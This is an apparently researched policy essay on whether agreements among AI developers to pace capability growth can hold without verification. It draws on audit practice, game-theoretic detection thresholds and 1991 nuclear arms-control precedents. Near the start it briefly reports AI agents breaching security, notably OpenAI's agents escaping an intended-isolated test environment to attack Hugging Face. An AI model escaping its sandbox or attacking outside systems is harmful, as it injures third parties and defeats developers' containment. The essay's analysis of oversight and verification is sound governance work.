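# Verifiability as a precondition for coordination among AI developers

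## What it means to check that an agreed control operated

Frontier developers are the companies and state bodies that train the most capable AI models. In 2026 several of them, and some governments, began to discuss agreements to advance AI capabilities more slowly than competition would push them to, or to run common safeguards as they advance. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, had called on AI companies in 2023 to stop training more powerful systems for six months, but development continued, according to The Straits Times' *Are we losing control of AI?*. Interest returned in 2026 as AI systems took over more of the work of building their successors (known as recursive self-improvement) and after a series of security breaches by AI agents. The most serious breach was an attack in July by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

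These agreements concern work inside private data centers. If a company promises to devote fewer chips to making its models more capable and then secretly breaks the promise, a rival may not notice until the next model comes out, and perhaps not even then, since a company can keep a model for internal use. The question is therefore whether such agreements can hold unless each party can check that the others' agreed controls operated.

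### Terms

"Agreement" covers many arrangements. *Coordinated Pausing*, an earlier proposal under which developers would stop work when a model shows dangerous capabilities in testing, has four versions. In one, developers pause voluntarily under public pressure. In another, they agree collectively to pause under certain conditions. In a third, they all submit their models to a single auditor and pause if any model fails. In the fourth, the law requires them to test and pause. A pacing agreement, the kind most at issue in 2026, is a commitment by developers or states to limit how fast they advance AI capabilities.

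A control is a measure that a party agrees to apply to its own AI work. Examples include testing a model before release, isolating a test environment from the internet, and limiting compute, which is the computing power used to train and run models (measured in chips, chip-hours or operations).

Monitoring means collecting evidence about a control, such as usage logs, chip counts and interviews with staff. Verification also includes judging whether that evidence shows that the party kept the agreement. Enforcement is what the other parties do about a violation, such as publicizing it, imposing fines or dropping their own commitments. Each step can happen without the next. A company may store years of logs that nobody outside reads, which is monitoring without verification. An auditor may find a clear breach but have no one to tell except the company that committed it, in which case enforcement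 probably won't follow.

In a neighboring field, the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) negotiates agreements with private companies to limit security risks from foreign investment. US law separately requires these agreements to be effective, verifiable, and both monitorable and enforceable, as a former CFIUS negotiator explains in Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*. The negotiator adds that government lawyers strike "believe" and "should" from such agreements because no one can show that a company violated a term that relies on those words.

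### Adopted, installed, operated

A developer that says "we isolate our dangerous tests from the internet" could mean any of three things:

- It has adopted the rule. The evidence is a policy document with a date and a signature.
- It has installed the control. The evidence is a test environment that an inspector can look at, with its network connections closed.
- The control ran for the whole agreed period and worked. The evidence has to cover every test in that period, including the ones at three in the morning that somebody set up in a hurry, and it has to show that nothing got out.

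The last two have differed in practice. OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face from an environment that OpenAI had designed to be isolated, through a flaw in another vendor's software.

Auditors have long distinguished between the design of a control and its operating effectiveness. The design is adequate if the control would achieve its purpose when competent people with the right authority carried it out as written. The control operates effectively if they do carry it out that way, consistently, over time. For example, a company may require that employees who leave lose access to its systems within a day. To assess the design, an auditor reads the rule and examines the process for closing accounts. To assess operation, the auditor gets the list of everyone who left during the year, picks a sample, and compares each person's last day with the time their account closed.

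The best-known use of the distinction is SOC 2, an audit report on how a service company protects its customers' data, based on criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. A Type I report gives the auditor's opinion on whether the controls were suitably designed and in place on one date. A Type II report covers a period, commonly three to twelve months, and adds an opinion on whether the controls operated effectively throughout it. It also lists the auditor's tests and any exceptions they found. Customers who care about security usually want the Type II report, because a company can put its controls in order just for the date a Type I report covers.

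Much outside testing of AI models is closer to Type I, and it is rushed. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (NPR, 2026) reports that SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology, had four business days with OpenAI's Astra model before its public release. According to a standard that several evaluators have adopted, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. SecureBio tested one model shortly before release, so its findings could not show how OpenAI had handled the model during the preceding months of training and internal use.

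The analogy with SOC 2 has limits, though. In an ordinary SOC 2 engagement, the company chooses and pays the auditor and largely writes its own list of controls, and the readers are mostly customers who want reassurance. Parties to a pacing agreement are rivals, and each could gain by cheating, so their auditor has to allow for the possibility that a company deliberately left entries off its list of departed employees or data centers.

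### A worked example: capping compute for capability research

ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, from December 2026, treats limits on companies' inputs and methods, such as compute or the use of AI to automate AI research, as the most representative form of pacing proposed so far. The most detailed compute limit is in *How to pace the US frontier*, by the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI development. It suggests that the US government could require each frontier company to spend at least 70% of its compute on external inference (running finished models for paying customers) and at least 25% on safety research that it publishes, leaving at most 5% for capability research (making models more powerful).

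Suppose that several companies agree to those shares and account for their use every quarter. One declares 1,000,000 chips, which gives it 90 million chip-days over 90 days. It may use 5% of them, or 4.5 million, for capability research. (The chip numbers are invented; only the percentages come from the proposal.) What would the other companies need to know to confirm that it complied?

They would need its total number of chips. The cap is a fraction of that total, so an error in the total makes the calculated share wrong. If the company rents another 100,000 chips through a subsidiary abroad, doesn't declare them, and puts them all on capability research, it has 150,000 chips on that work out of 1,100,000. The true share is about 13.6%, nearly three times the cap, but the declared books still show exactly 5%, and even a careful audit of the declared chips would not reveal the difference.

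Auditors would also need to know how the company classifies its jobs, which is difficult partly because people can disagree in good faith about what belongs in each category. The AI Futures Project expects regulators to find it very hard to tell safety research from capability research, since most projects are probably a mixture and the company always knows more than the regulator. If one fifth of the "safety" compute is really capability work, the capability share doubles from 5% to 10%. Compute classified as inference can also contribute to training. An outside firm could pay to generate training data with the company's models and send it back, or the company could train on the logs of its customers' use. The AI Futures Project would ban both practices, so auditors would have to check for them too.

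The AI Futures Project would address the classification problem by requiring companies to publish the results of all their safety work and, with some exceptions, the code. An auditor would then check whether the company published the work, which is much easier than deciding what the work was for. A company that used its safety share for capability research would also be giving the benefits to its competitors. But researchers may keep their best production code out of safety experiments if they have to publish it, which would make the experiments less relevant. The AI Futures Project would therefore begin with a safety share of only 5%, small enough to tolerate even if all of it went to capabilities, and raise the share as the arrangement was shown to work. Even for full compliance at 25%, it assumes in its modeling that the safety work would advance capabilities as much as another 5% of compute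 would.

Records can also be incomplete. Suppose that the company's usage logs for three days are missing. With a million chips, that is 3 million chip-days, two thirds of the quarterly allowance for capability research. A storage system may have failed, in which case treating the gap as cheating would be a false alarm, a finding of violation against a party that complied. Or the company may have used those days for research beyond its allowance. The other parties can't tell which from the gap alone, so they need a way to establish that the records are complete, separately from whether the records they have are accurate.

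The difference between checking on a date and checking over a period also matters most here. If the company puts 20% of its chips on capability research for the first 30 days of the quarter and none for the remaining 60, its average is 6.7%, which violates the cap. But an inspector who arrives on day 80 finds a share of zero, and the company appears to comply. An equivalent of the Type I report, however competent, is therefore close to useless for a cap on a quarterly average.

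The AI Futures Project would prefer that auditors with extensive access inside each company do the checking. It thinks interviews with whistleblowers, along with legal protection for them, might be enough if the government were willing to impose harsh penalties.

### Who the parties might be

If all the parties are companies in one country, they answer to the same courts, and their government can compel each of them to disclose its records. Competition law is more likely to be the obstacle. Holland & Knight, a US law firm, warns that a court could see a pacing agreement as a restriction of output among competitors under the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute. If the court found the restriction "naked", meaning that its only purpose was to limit production, the agreement would be illegal outright, and a safety rationale would be unlikely to save it. Otherwise, the court would weigh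 the agreement's benefits against the harm to competition. Checking compliance also raises antitrust concerns, because rivals who exchange chip counts and job records are sharing commercially sensitive information. They could avoid much of that legal risk by having a third party inspect the records and report only whether each company complied, though this wouldn't make an unlawful cap lawful.

Companies in different countries don't share a common court. An auditor would need access in two or more countries, where laws may forbid companies to send the relevant records abroad and governments may regard domestic AI companies as strategic assets. Even a sincere company may be unable to promise that its government won't order it to break the agreement. If the chips are in a third country, neither company's home regulator controls them.

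States have tools that companies lack. A government can watch the construction of data centers and power supplies with its own satellites (an example of what arms control negotiators call national technical means), and it can compel every company on its territory to keep logs. But it can also hide things better than any company can, and no court has authority over it. War on the Rocks' *Proving the Negative* examines a deliberately demanding case in which the United States and China must declare in advance any training run above a set amount of compute, and may carry it out only under monitoring. Checking declared runs is easier than establishing that no undeclared run took place anywhere, because the latter would depend on cooperation from every other country that hosts the relevant chips and cloud services.

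Willingness is a separate matter. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reported that after meeting Xi Jinping in September 2026, Donald Trump told reporters the United States was leading in AI and added, "I'm not looking to open it up."

### What people proposed and signed in 2026

Four texts from the second half of 2026 come up repeatedly. The first is "Pacing the Frontier," an open letter that employees of frontier AI companies published on July 28. Simon Willison, who blogs about software and AI, counted 1,324 signatures, including that of OpenAI's chief scientist. The signers wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" (quoted in Fortune, 2026) and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools.

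Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, set out three steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), an essay published on September 12. Anthropic committed unilaterally to the first, which is to give embedded evaluators, independent assessors who work inside the company, ongoing, employee-like access. He called this the key step for making any pacing commitment verifiable.

The two remaining texts date from the last week of September. One is the White House fact sheet on the US–China dialogue, which The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes. The other is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary one-page document. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) reproduces much of its wording. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred term for AI.)

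| Text | Parties | Substance | Provision for checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Pacing the Frontier" letter, July 28 | More than 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies | A request for US support in building the tools for pacing; no call to slow down now | None yet; the signers' complaint is that the tools are missing |
| *We Must Pace the Frontier*, September 12 | Amodei; Anthropic is bound by the first step only | Embedded evaluators; common standards and limits among companies in democracies; coordination with authoritarian governments | Evaluators verify that the company follows its safety practices and commitments, and report incidents; between states, verification remains an open challenge |
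| US–China Super Intelligence Dialogue, announced September 25–26 | The two governments | Talks on risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November; a channel for incidents | None; the governments announced no limit that anyone could check |
| White House Accord on Super Intelligence, September 29 | Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI | Four layers: internal controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor or evaluator, a board committee | The internal team and the outside auditor each assess whether the controls "are operating as intended" |

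The accord is the most interesting of these for the distinction between design and operation, because its drafters came down on the right side of it. "Operating as intended" is very nearly the auditors' phrase for operating effectiveness, and the signers applied it to an outside assessor as well as to their own staff. What they left open is whose intention counts. They set no common controls, and, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out, no common auditor or test method either. Each company's auditor reports to a committee of that company's own board. That might well make each company safer. It does little for a rival that is trying to decide whether to hold back, since the rival never sees the result, and it falls well short of the single shared auditor in *Coordinated Pausing*. The former CFIUS negotiator's complaint applies too: the accord introduces its four layers with the words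 "we believe each company should implement," and the firmest promise the negotiator found, a "will," concerns holding meetings. (The signers do also write that their companies are "committed to doing this," which is stronger than "believe," if still vague about what would count as failing.)

Amodei's evaluators would go further in checking operation. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes him as saying that they can check "at the level of nuts and bolts" whether a company follows the practices it claims to follow. Elham Tabassi of the Brookings Institution was less convinced, saying in the Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* that independent auditing remains a "voluntarily-provided, company-controlled" move until companies settle their measures and make them public.

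In November, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed more specific limits, which developers would agree not to cross until researchers can understand and monitor AI behavior to some agreed standard. The limits would be based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, endorsed the idea, though Pachocki gave no figure for the first limit, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI's chief scientist proposes industry limits on AI development*. A perplexity score depends on the test text, so the parties would have to agree on that text and keep it out of everyone's training data. They would also have to make sure that each company submitted all its models, including the ones it never intends to release.

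*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines five principles for US legislation and reports that Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators. Amodei proposes that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a more capable new model to help build later ones. Anthropic plans to try a 14-day wait, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). A waiting period is easier to check than a compute cap because the total number of chips matters less. The checker still has to know when training ended and whether anyone inside the company used the model for research during the wait, which again requires complete records over a period.

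Anthropic has delayed the main training run of its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to strengthen its security and alignment work. A rival deciding whether to match that delay would have to take Amodei's word that the run had not started early, unless someone with access to Anthropic's computing clusters could confirm it.

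## The case that agreements are only as strong as the ability to check them

A company that can't confirm Anthropic's delay has a reason to keep training at full speed. If its rivals can't check on it either, it has a second reason, since it could announce a delay of its own, break it and probably get away with it. People who think verification is a precondition for coordination base their case on this combination of the fear of falling behind and the temptation to cheat.

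These sources differ in how strongly they make the claim. The firmest version is in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 essay on recursive self-improvement. It says a meaningful pause would need well-resourced labs in several countries to stop under the same conditions, and "would also require that each can verify that the others have actually stopped" (a passage quoted by the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank). *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) is about as firm, saying that agreements on such a high-stakes technology "must be backed by verification mechanisms." *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) more cautiously says that verification "could be crucial," since states may refuse limits if they can't trust others to keep them. Amodei's claim is weaker still. The Indian Express quotes him as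 saying that voluntary standard-setting among companies "will go better" with the verifiability that embedded evaluators provide. Coordination can benefit from verification without requiring it, and the argument below supports a requirement only under certain conditions.

The idea is older than the debate about pacing. In *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2020) defined verifiable claims as falsifiable statements whose likelihood people can assess with evidence and arguments. They focused on claims that AI systems are safe, secure, fair or protective of privacy, not on limits on speed. But they also wanted to answer whether a developer can verify that its competitors will "follow best practices rather than cut corners to gain an advantage." Published principles don't settle that. They point out that airline passengers trust the technologies, laws and institutions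 that keep planes safe, rather than a manufacturer's PR campaign about safety. They accepted that, for most claims about AI development, evidence can only make the claim look more or less likely. They also noted that the ability to verify claims would be insufficient on its own, partly because some important claims can't be verified at all.

### The argument in steps

The argument has four premises:

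1. Restraint is costly to the party that exercises it.
2. Each party would still rather have everyone hold back than have everyone race.
3. Each party fears being the only one to hold back.
4. Nobody can reward restraint, or punish cheating, that they can't observe.

If all four hold, parties that can't observe one another will race, although every one of them would prefer not to.

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, worked through the first three premises for companies. (All three were at OpenAI at the time.) If one company cuts its spending on safety to develop faster, its expected place in the race improves and everyone else's gets worse, so the others have a reason to cut too. Once they all have, they are in roughly the same order as before, but with riskier systems. The pressure depends on how valuable it is to be first. A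 company that gets there early can attract scarce chips, data and staff, and its customers may find it inconvenient to switch later. Askell and colleagues concede that late entrants often do better in other markets, and that companies have less reason to race if the same is true of AI.

By 2026, many people inside the companies seemed to accept the first three premises. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that the employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier" acknowledged that no lab could risk slowing down unilaterally, and that Altman said he thought pacing more capable models was "in everyone's interest." These statements are decent evidence that companies fear slowing down alone, but weaker evidence that each company prefers mutual restraint to a race, because a company that expected to win could say the same things without giving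 anything up.

Competition among AI companies becomes a case for verification if they cannot observe each other's restraint. From outside, a company that gives up two months of training looks the same as one that only says it did, so its rivals have no more reason to match the real sacrifice than the false one. Askell and colleagues write that some openness about how companies develop AI "is critical in allowing reputation to play its stabilizing role in cooperation." They mention that some participants in discussions about lethal autonomous weapons had cited the difficulty of monitoring as a reason not to agree to strict rules.

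The problem is worse between states, which have no court above them. As an appendix to *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* explains, they generally rely on reciprocity to enforce arms control agreements: if one state violates the agreement, the others can develop the weapon too. But states can respond to a violation only if they can detect it. A state that can't see what its rivals are doing may also assume that they are cheating in secret and cheat as well. The agreement can then fail even if nobody had been breaking it.

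Most of the support for the fourth premise is theoretical, but Askell and colleagues offer one comparison between real programs. The US chemical industry regulates itself through a program called Responsible Care, and the nuclear power industry through the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants. Observers generally consider the nuclear program more successful. Askell and colleagues suggest this may be because it has an agreement with a government regulator that can monitor it and impose meaningful sanctions. Two industries are very little evidence, though, and they differ in other ways. For instance, an accident at one nuclear plant can turn the public against all of them, which gives the operators an unusually strong interest in each other's safety.

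### Temptation and fear

Game theorists distinguish two situations that fit the argument, and checking serves a different purpose in each. In both, two parties choose at the same time whether to hold back or race. The situations differ in whether a party would rather cheat on a rival that holds back or hold back too. The numbers below are arbitrary scores for how good each outcome is for one party, and the letters are conventional.

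| Outcome for one party | Prisoner's dilemma | Assurance game |
|---|---|---|
| It races while the other holds back (T) | 4 | 3 |
| Both hold back (R) | 3 | 4 |
| Both race (P) | 1 | 1 |
| It holds back while the other races (S) | 0 | 0 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, each party does better by racing, whatever the other does. Its payoff is 4 instead of 3 if the other holds back, and 1 instead of 0 if the other races. Both therefore race and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by holding back. In the assurance game, or stag hunt, a party prefers to hold back if it is sure the other will. It races only if it is too worried that the other will race.

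To see how worried that is, let p be the probability that a party assigns to the other holding back. Following the condition that Askell and colleagues use, it should hold back if

pR + (1 − p)S > pT + (1 − p)P.

If p is the probability that the rival holds back, the prisoner's dilemma scores give an expected 3p for holding back and 3p + 1 for racing, so racing is always better by 1. Trust alone can't help, since even a party certain that its rival will hold back does better by racing. With the assurance scores, holding back gives 4p and racing gives 2p + 1, so a party should hold back whenever p is above one half.

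In the prisoner's dilemma, checking has to deter cheating by making it less profitable, which it does by giving the other party a chance to find out and respond. In the assurance game, nobody wants to cheat on a partner that complies, so checking only has to provide enough reassurance, and a fairly poor check may be sufficient. Suppose a company thinks there is a 40% chance that its rival is holding back, which is too low for the company to hold back itself. An inspector who would catch a cheater only half the time, but would never accuse a company that complied, then visits the rival and finds nothing. Out of 100 such rivals, the 40 that complied would pass, and so would 30 of the 60 cheaters. The probability that a rival that passes is holding back is therefore 40 in 70, or 57%, and the company should now hold back as well. Its rival needs the same reassurance in return.

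Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* argues that verification would allow both countries to pace AI "without having to naively trust one another." Amodo is a hardware firm that builds verification tools, so it has an interest in this conclusion. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) makes a similar argument using a model in which a leader that doesn't know how close its rival is to deploying artificial general intelligence hurries to deploy first. If reliable monitoring shows that the rival will be unable to deploy for a long time, the leader can wait and put safety first. But this reassurance depends on what the monitoring finds, and in some other models of AI races, better information about a rival makes the race more dangerous.

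Axios calls the position of AI developers a classic prisoner's dilemma. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), which concerns a race between states to build artificial superintelligence, instead describes a trust dilemma, or assurance game. On that view, states need some trust to cooperate, but always less than certainty, and because a race would be so dangerous, verification could be "far from perfect" and still suffice. Which description fits depends on what a successful cheater would get. A party would be tempted to cheat if it would gain a lasting commercial or military lead, but if it would most likely get a system that it couldn't control, a sensible party would prefer mutual restraint even if it were certain to get away with cheating.

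I don't think

 they would want to cheat, a cautious executive might say of a rival, and be wrong, because the two companies may disagree about the danger. Askell and colleagues warn that a less cautious company will see a lower cost in failing to reciprocate. One company may then be in an assurance game while the other is in a prisoner's dilemma, and neither can read the other's scores. A cautious company that can't tell which kind of rival it has would need checks strong enough to deter, even if reassurance would have been sufficient.

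### How likely detection has to be

In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, the threat of retaliation cannot deter cheating, because there is no later round in which to retaliate. Suppose the parties play repeatedly, say once a quarter. If one cheats, the other detects it with probability q in each period, and once it does, both race from then on. Let d be the weight that a party puts on the next period relative to the present one. This weight may be low because the party is impatient or because it thinks the race may be over by then.

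Cheating for one period gains T − R. If the other party detects it, the cheater gets P instead of R in every later period, which costs it R − P each time. Weighted by d for the next period, d² for the one after and so on, those losses add up to (R − P) × d/(1 − d). The cheater suffers them only with probability q, so compliance pays if

q × (R − P) × d/(1 − d) ≥ T − R,

or, rearranged,

q ≥ (1 − d)(T − R) / (d(R − P)).

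The same threshold applies to a party that plans to cheat in every period until someone notices. It gains more but risks detection more often, and the two effects cancel.

The table gives the required q for the prisoner's dilemma scores above and for a version in which cheating scores 10 instead of 4. If d reflects only the chance that the race is still going next period, the race is expected to last 1/(1 − d) periods, including the current one.

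| d | Expected length of the race | Required q if T = 4 | Required q if T = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 periods | about 6% | about 39% |
| 0.8 | 5 periods | 12.5% | 87.5% |
| 0.5 | 2 periods | 50% | impossible |
| 1/3 | 1.5 periods | 100% | impossible |
| 0.25 | 1.3 periods | impossible | impossible |

The 6% in the top row is surprisingly low. A company that cheated every quarter for ten quarters would have a better than even chance of never being caught, yet cheating wouldn't be worthwhile, because each time the company would risk a long period of valuable cooperation for a small gain. But the required probability, q, is always above zero as long as cheating brings any extra gain and the future counts for less than the present. In this sense, the model supports the strong claim that coordination requires verification, or at least some way for cheating to come to light, such as a leak.

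"Impossible" means that the formula gives a probability above 100%. With T = 4, this happens whenever d is below one third. Cheating would then be worthwhile even if the other party could detect every violation, because too little of the future is left for the punishment to matter. With T = 10, the cutoff rises to about 0.78. So if a secret lead would be worth a great deal, even parties that expect the race to last four more periods can't deter each other by threatening to resume racing.

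### A race that may end soon

A lot therefore depends on how long the parties expect the race to last. If each period is a quarter, d = 0.9 corresponds to a race expected to last two and a half years, and d = 1/3 to one expected to last four and a half months. Askell and colleagues suggested in 2019 that AI development might be a perpetual race, in which companies keep trying to stay ahead and nobody finally wins. They described the case for a definite endpoint as speculative, but added that if progress were fast enough, the situation might be more like a one-shot game than a repeated one, and the incentive to cooperate would be weaker.

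Seven years later, the companies are taking that possibility more seriously. Anthropic wrote that AI capable of designing its own successor isn't inevitable but "could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for." A developer that believes this, and also believes that the first to build it will stay ahead, should give little weight to the periods after that point. The belief that makes a pacing agreement seem urgent therefore also makes it harder to enforce. And if both parties knew which period would be the last, cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma would collapse. Neither could punish cheating in the final period, so both would cheat then. The threat to end cooperation would therefore be empty in the period before, and so on back to the start.

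Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, a working paper in economics, models a related problem for two countries that agree to pause. One leads by six months. If the follower secretly resumes work, the leader has to find out and restart before the follower overtakes it. In Gan's example, the follower gets 2.5 from mutual compliance, 3.2 from a breakout that the leader fails to answer, and 1.0 if the leader detects the breakout in time and the race resumes. Cheating thus offers a gain of 0.7 against a possible loss of 1.5, and the follower breaks even when the chance of timely detection is 0.7/2.2, or about 32%. (These scores are chosen for illustration, as are most of the model's other inputs.)

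A 32% chance of detection deters only a follower that weighs its options as assumed in the model. A follower that attempted a breakout anyway would succeed 68% of the time, so parties that want to prevent a breakout, not just make it unattractive, would need much better detection.

The required monitoring also increases as the pause goes on. Gan assumes that both countries double their compute every six months during the pause, so a follower that cheats later has more chips to cheat with. At the start, it would need 12 months to catch up with the paused leader. After two years of full compliance, it would need only 5.7 months, even though the gap in capabilities hasn't changed. To keep the chance of timely detection at 32%, the monitors would have to produce findings about twice as fast. After about 19 months in the example, maintaining that chance of detection costs more than the countries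 gain from cooperating. The pause in Plan A, the AI Futures Project scenario that motivates the paper, lasts five years.

Closer rivals have even less time. If the follower had as much compute as the leader and was still six months behind, it would catch up in 4.4 months, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring from the start. That rules out an agreement at Gan's baseline cost, but not at half that cost. All this suggests building the tools well before anyone needs them. The Institute for Progress, a US think tank, recommends that the US government use its AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures.

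### Where real agreements depart from the formula

The formula assumes two parties. Six companies' leaders signed the White House accord, and a pacing agreement that mattered would probably need Chinese developers too. Suppose restraint benefits a company only if all the others hold back too, and the company is 90% confident that each of five rivals will hold back, independently of the others. Its confidence that all five will do so is then 59%, slightly above the threshold of one half in the assurance game. At 85% each, it falls to 44%, and the company should race. More parties also make it less clear who should respond to a violation. If all of them resume racing, they punish the compliant companies as well as the violator.

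The formula also assumes that everyone can tell cheating from compliance. Askell and colleagues acknowledge that real agreements may have no clear line between the two, for example because safety research and capability research overlap. The formula leaves out false alarms as well. If the first finding of a violation ended cooperation for good, a storage failure that wiped three days of logs could destroy an agreement that everyone had kept.

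The cheater also has to lose its advantage once the others find out. In the formula, both parties then go back to racing on equal terms, but a company that has trained in secret for six months keeps the model it trained. If that head start made the resumed race worth 2 instead of 1 to the company, the required probability of detection would double, to about 11% at d = 0.9 and 100% at d = 0.5.

The assumption most likely to cause trouble, I.e. that the other party would really respond,

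 gets less attention than detection does. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of verification and enforcement mechanisms for international AI agreements, treats detection as the endpoint of its analysis and leaves open what response would follow and what it would take for that response to deter.

In the prisoner's dilemma, the threat to resume racing is credible because a party facing a racing rival scores 1 by racing too and 0 by holding back. Someone who thinks a race would probably end in catastrophe may not accept those scores. For that person, two countries racing could be worse than one, and the best reply to a detected violation might be to keep holding back. A rival that expected this would have no reason to fear detection.

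Gan finds this result when he replaces his illustrative risks with ones from a scenario based on the AI Futures Project's figures, in which a race starting when the pause begins has an 80% chance of catastrophe. The leader would rather wait than respond to a breakout, so no amount of monitoring deters the follower. The threat becomes credible only after about six months of safety research during the pause have made a race more survivable. By then the follower's catch-up time is already shrinking, and at the baseline cost of monitoring, the agreement can hold only from about month 6 to month 10. For the first six months, the two countries would need some other reason to comply, or a response to cheating that is less dangerous than resuming the race.

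## The case that agreements can work with little or no verification

Companies and states keep many promises that nobody checks. They may have little to gain by breaking them, fear that word will get out anyway, or have wanted to do the promised thing all along. People who think agreements can work with little verification can accept that a secret attempt to gain a decisive lead would be hard to deter, but they think most of what AI developers might agree on is unlike that case. They mainly dispute two premises of the argument for verification: that restraint requires sacrifice, and that nobody can respond to cheating without a system for observing it.

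Restraint may put a developer at little net disadvantage, because many safeguards protect the company that adopts them. A developer whose agents break out of a test environment has to face the victims, the regulators and the press, whatever its rivals do. If it thinks such an accident is likely enough, it will isolate its tests even if everyone else stops doing so, and no inspection is needed to deter it from cheating. But outsiders bear part of the harm from an accident, so a company left to itself will probably take too little care. Liability partly corrects this. For instance, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) explains that California's SB-53 allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of a developer's own published safety framework. That sum is trivial for a frontier developer, however, and such fines also give companies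 a reason to promise less in their frameworks.

Cheating can also come to light without inspectors. Suppose that 200 employees would have to know about a secret training run, and that each has a 1 in 1,000 chance per quarter of telling someone outside. The chance that at least one of them talks is about 18%. In the earlier example of a race expected to last five quarters, 12.5% was enough to deter. (The calculation treats the employees as independent, which is generous, since they share an employer, its lawyers and often a large stake in its success.)

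A company may lose customers, staff and the goodwill of regulators once its breach is public. *Coordinated Pausing* adds that cloud providers could write pauses into their terms of service and restrict access to computing power during a pause. It also warns that public pressure may fade if pauses are rare, and that a model could be profitable enough to outweigh any damage to a company's reputation.

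Finally, one party can go first and hope that others follow. When Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators in September 2026, Altman called it a "great idea" and said OpenAI would do the same, the Los Angeles Times reported. Neither company waited for a treaty or a law. Separate promises may also carry less antitrust risk than a joint one, which is why *Coordinated Pausing* suggests that developers could each commit to pausing without discussing it with the others.

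### Arms control without inspectors

States have more experience with this approach. On September 27, 1991, US President George H. W. Bush announced on television that the United States would eliminate its ground-launched tactical nuclear weapons (short-range battlefield weapons), remove tactical weapons from surface ships and attack submarines, and take its strategic bombers off alert, whether or not the Soviet Union responded. *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives of 1991-1992* (Koch, 2012) describes bomber crews taxiing their planes away from the alert area the next morning. By the end of that day, for the first time in over 30 years, no US bomber was on alert.

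Mikhail Gorbachev replied eight days later with a similar list, and Boris Yeltsin reaffirmed it for Russia in January 1992. These statements, which became known as the Presidential Nuclear Initiatives, gave neither side a right to inspect anything or see the other's data.

According to Sokov and Potter's *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives, 1991-1992*, the two countries soon disagreed about "central storage," where each had promised to put some of its warheads. To the United States, this meant depots far from the bases with the missiles, ships and aircraft. Russia took it to mean any depot run by the defense ministry department in charge of nuclear weapons, and some of those were at naval bases. The leaders had also promised to cut shares of their arsenals without saying how large the arsenals were. When Russia announced in 2004 that it had eliminated 75% of the Soviet tactical weapons,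 outsiders did not know what total the percentage referred to. Later that year Russia said it no longer considered itself bound by its promises, but it seems to have finished carrying them out two or three years later. The United States had finished in 2003, five years behind its original schedule.

Sokov and Potter still judge the initiatives a success, crediting them with removing at least 25,000 tactical weapons, a deeper cut than any treaty has achieved. NTI, a US nonprofit that works on nuclear security, puts the number at perhaps 17,000. The two sources may be counting somewhat different things, but the gap of 8,000 weapons roughly indicates how much remains unknown.

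Bush and Gorbachev's nuclear cuts are strong evidence that rivals can make large cuts without verification, but weaker evidence that they can do so when cheating is tempting. Each government had reasons to cut even if the other didn't. Bush worried that the collapsing Soviet state would lose control of its weapons, and he wanted to save money. A Soviet official estimated that Gorbachev's measures would save 11 billion roubles (Bidgood and Revill, *Arms Control in a Time of Mistrust*, 2026). Both governments also kept thousands of long-range warheads, so a hidden stock of nuclear artillery shells would have gained neither of them much.

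Gorbachev had less success with an earlier offer. In 1985 he stopped Soviet nuclear tests and invited the United States to do the same. He renewed the moratorium several times, but the United States kept testing. Ronald Reagan told reporters that the Soviets had "finished their tests" and wanted to stop the Americans from catching up. The United States was developing a new generation of nuclear weapons at the time, while the Soviet program had slowed. By 1991 both countries had largely completed their programs. Bidgood and Revill, who caution against generalizing from the three cases they study, suggest that unilateral steps may work better once weapons development has leveled off.

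AI development had not leveled off in 2026, so the 1985 case is probably the closer parallel. A competitor could say that Anthropic had needed its six-week delay anyway, much as Reagan said of the moratorium. For this reason, Bidgood and Revill recommend steps that are costly and hard to reverse. Delaying a training run is costly, but a company can reverse it in an afternoon.

The Moscow Treaty of 2002 is weaker evidence that agreements can work without verification than its reputation suggests. George W. Bush, citing his father's initiatives, wanted to cut long-range nuclear forces without a formal agreement, while Vladimir Putin wanted a binding treaty. They settled on a very short one that limited each side to 1,700 to 2,200 deployed strategic warheads by December 31, 2012. It had no verification provisions and did not require either side to destroy the warheads it removed. It was also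 due to expire on the day the limit took effect, so either country could have complied for one day and increased its forces the next.

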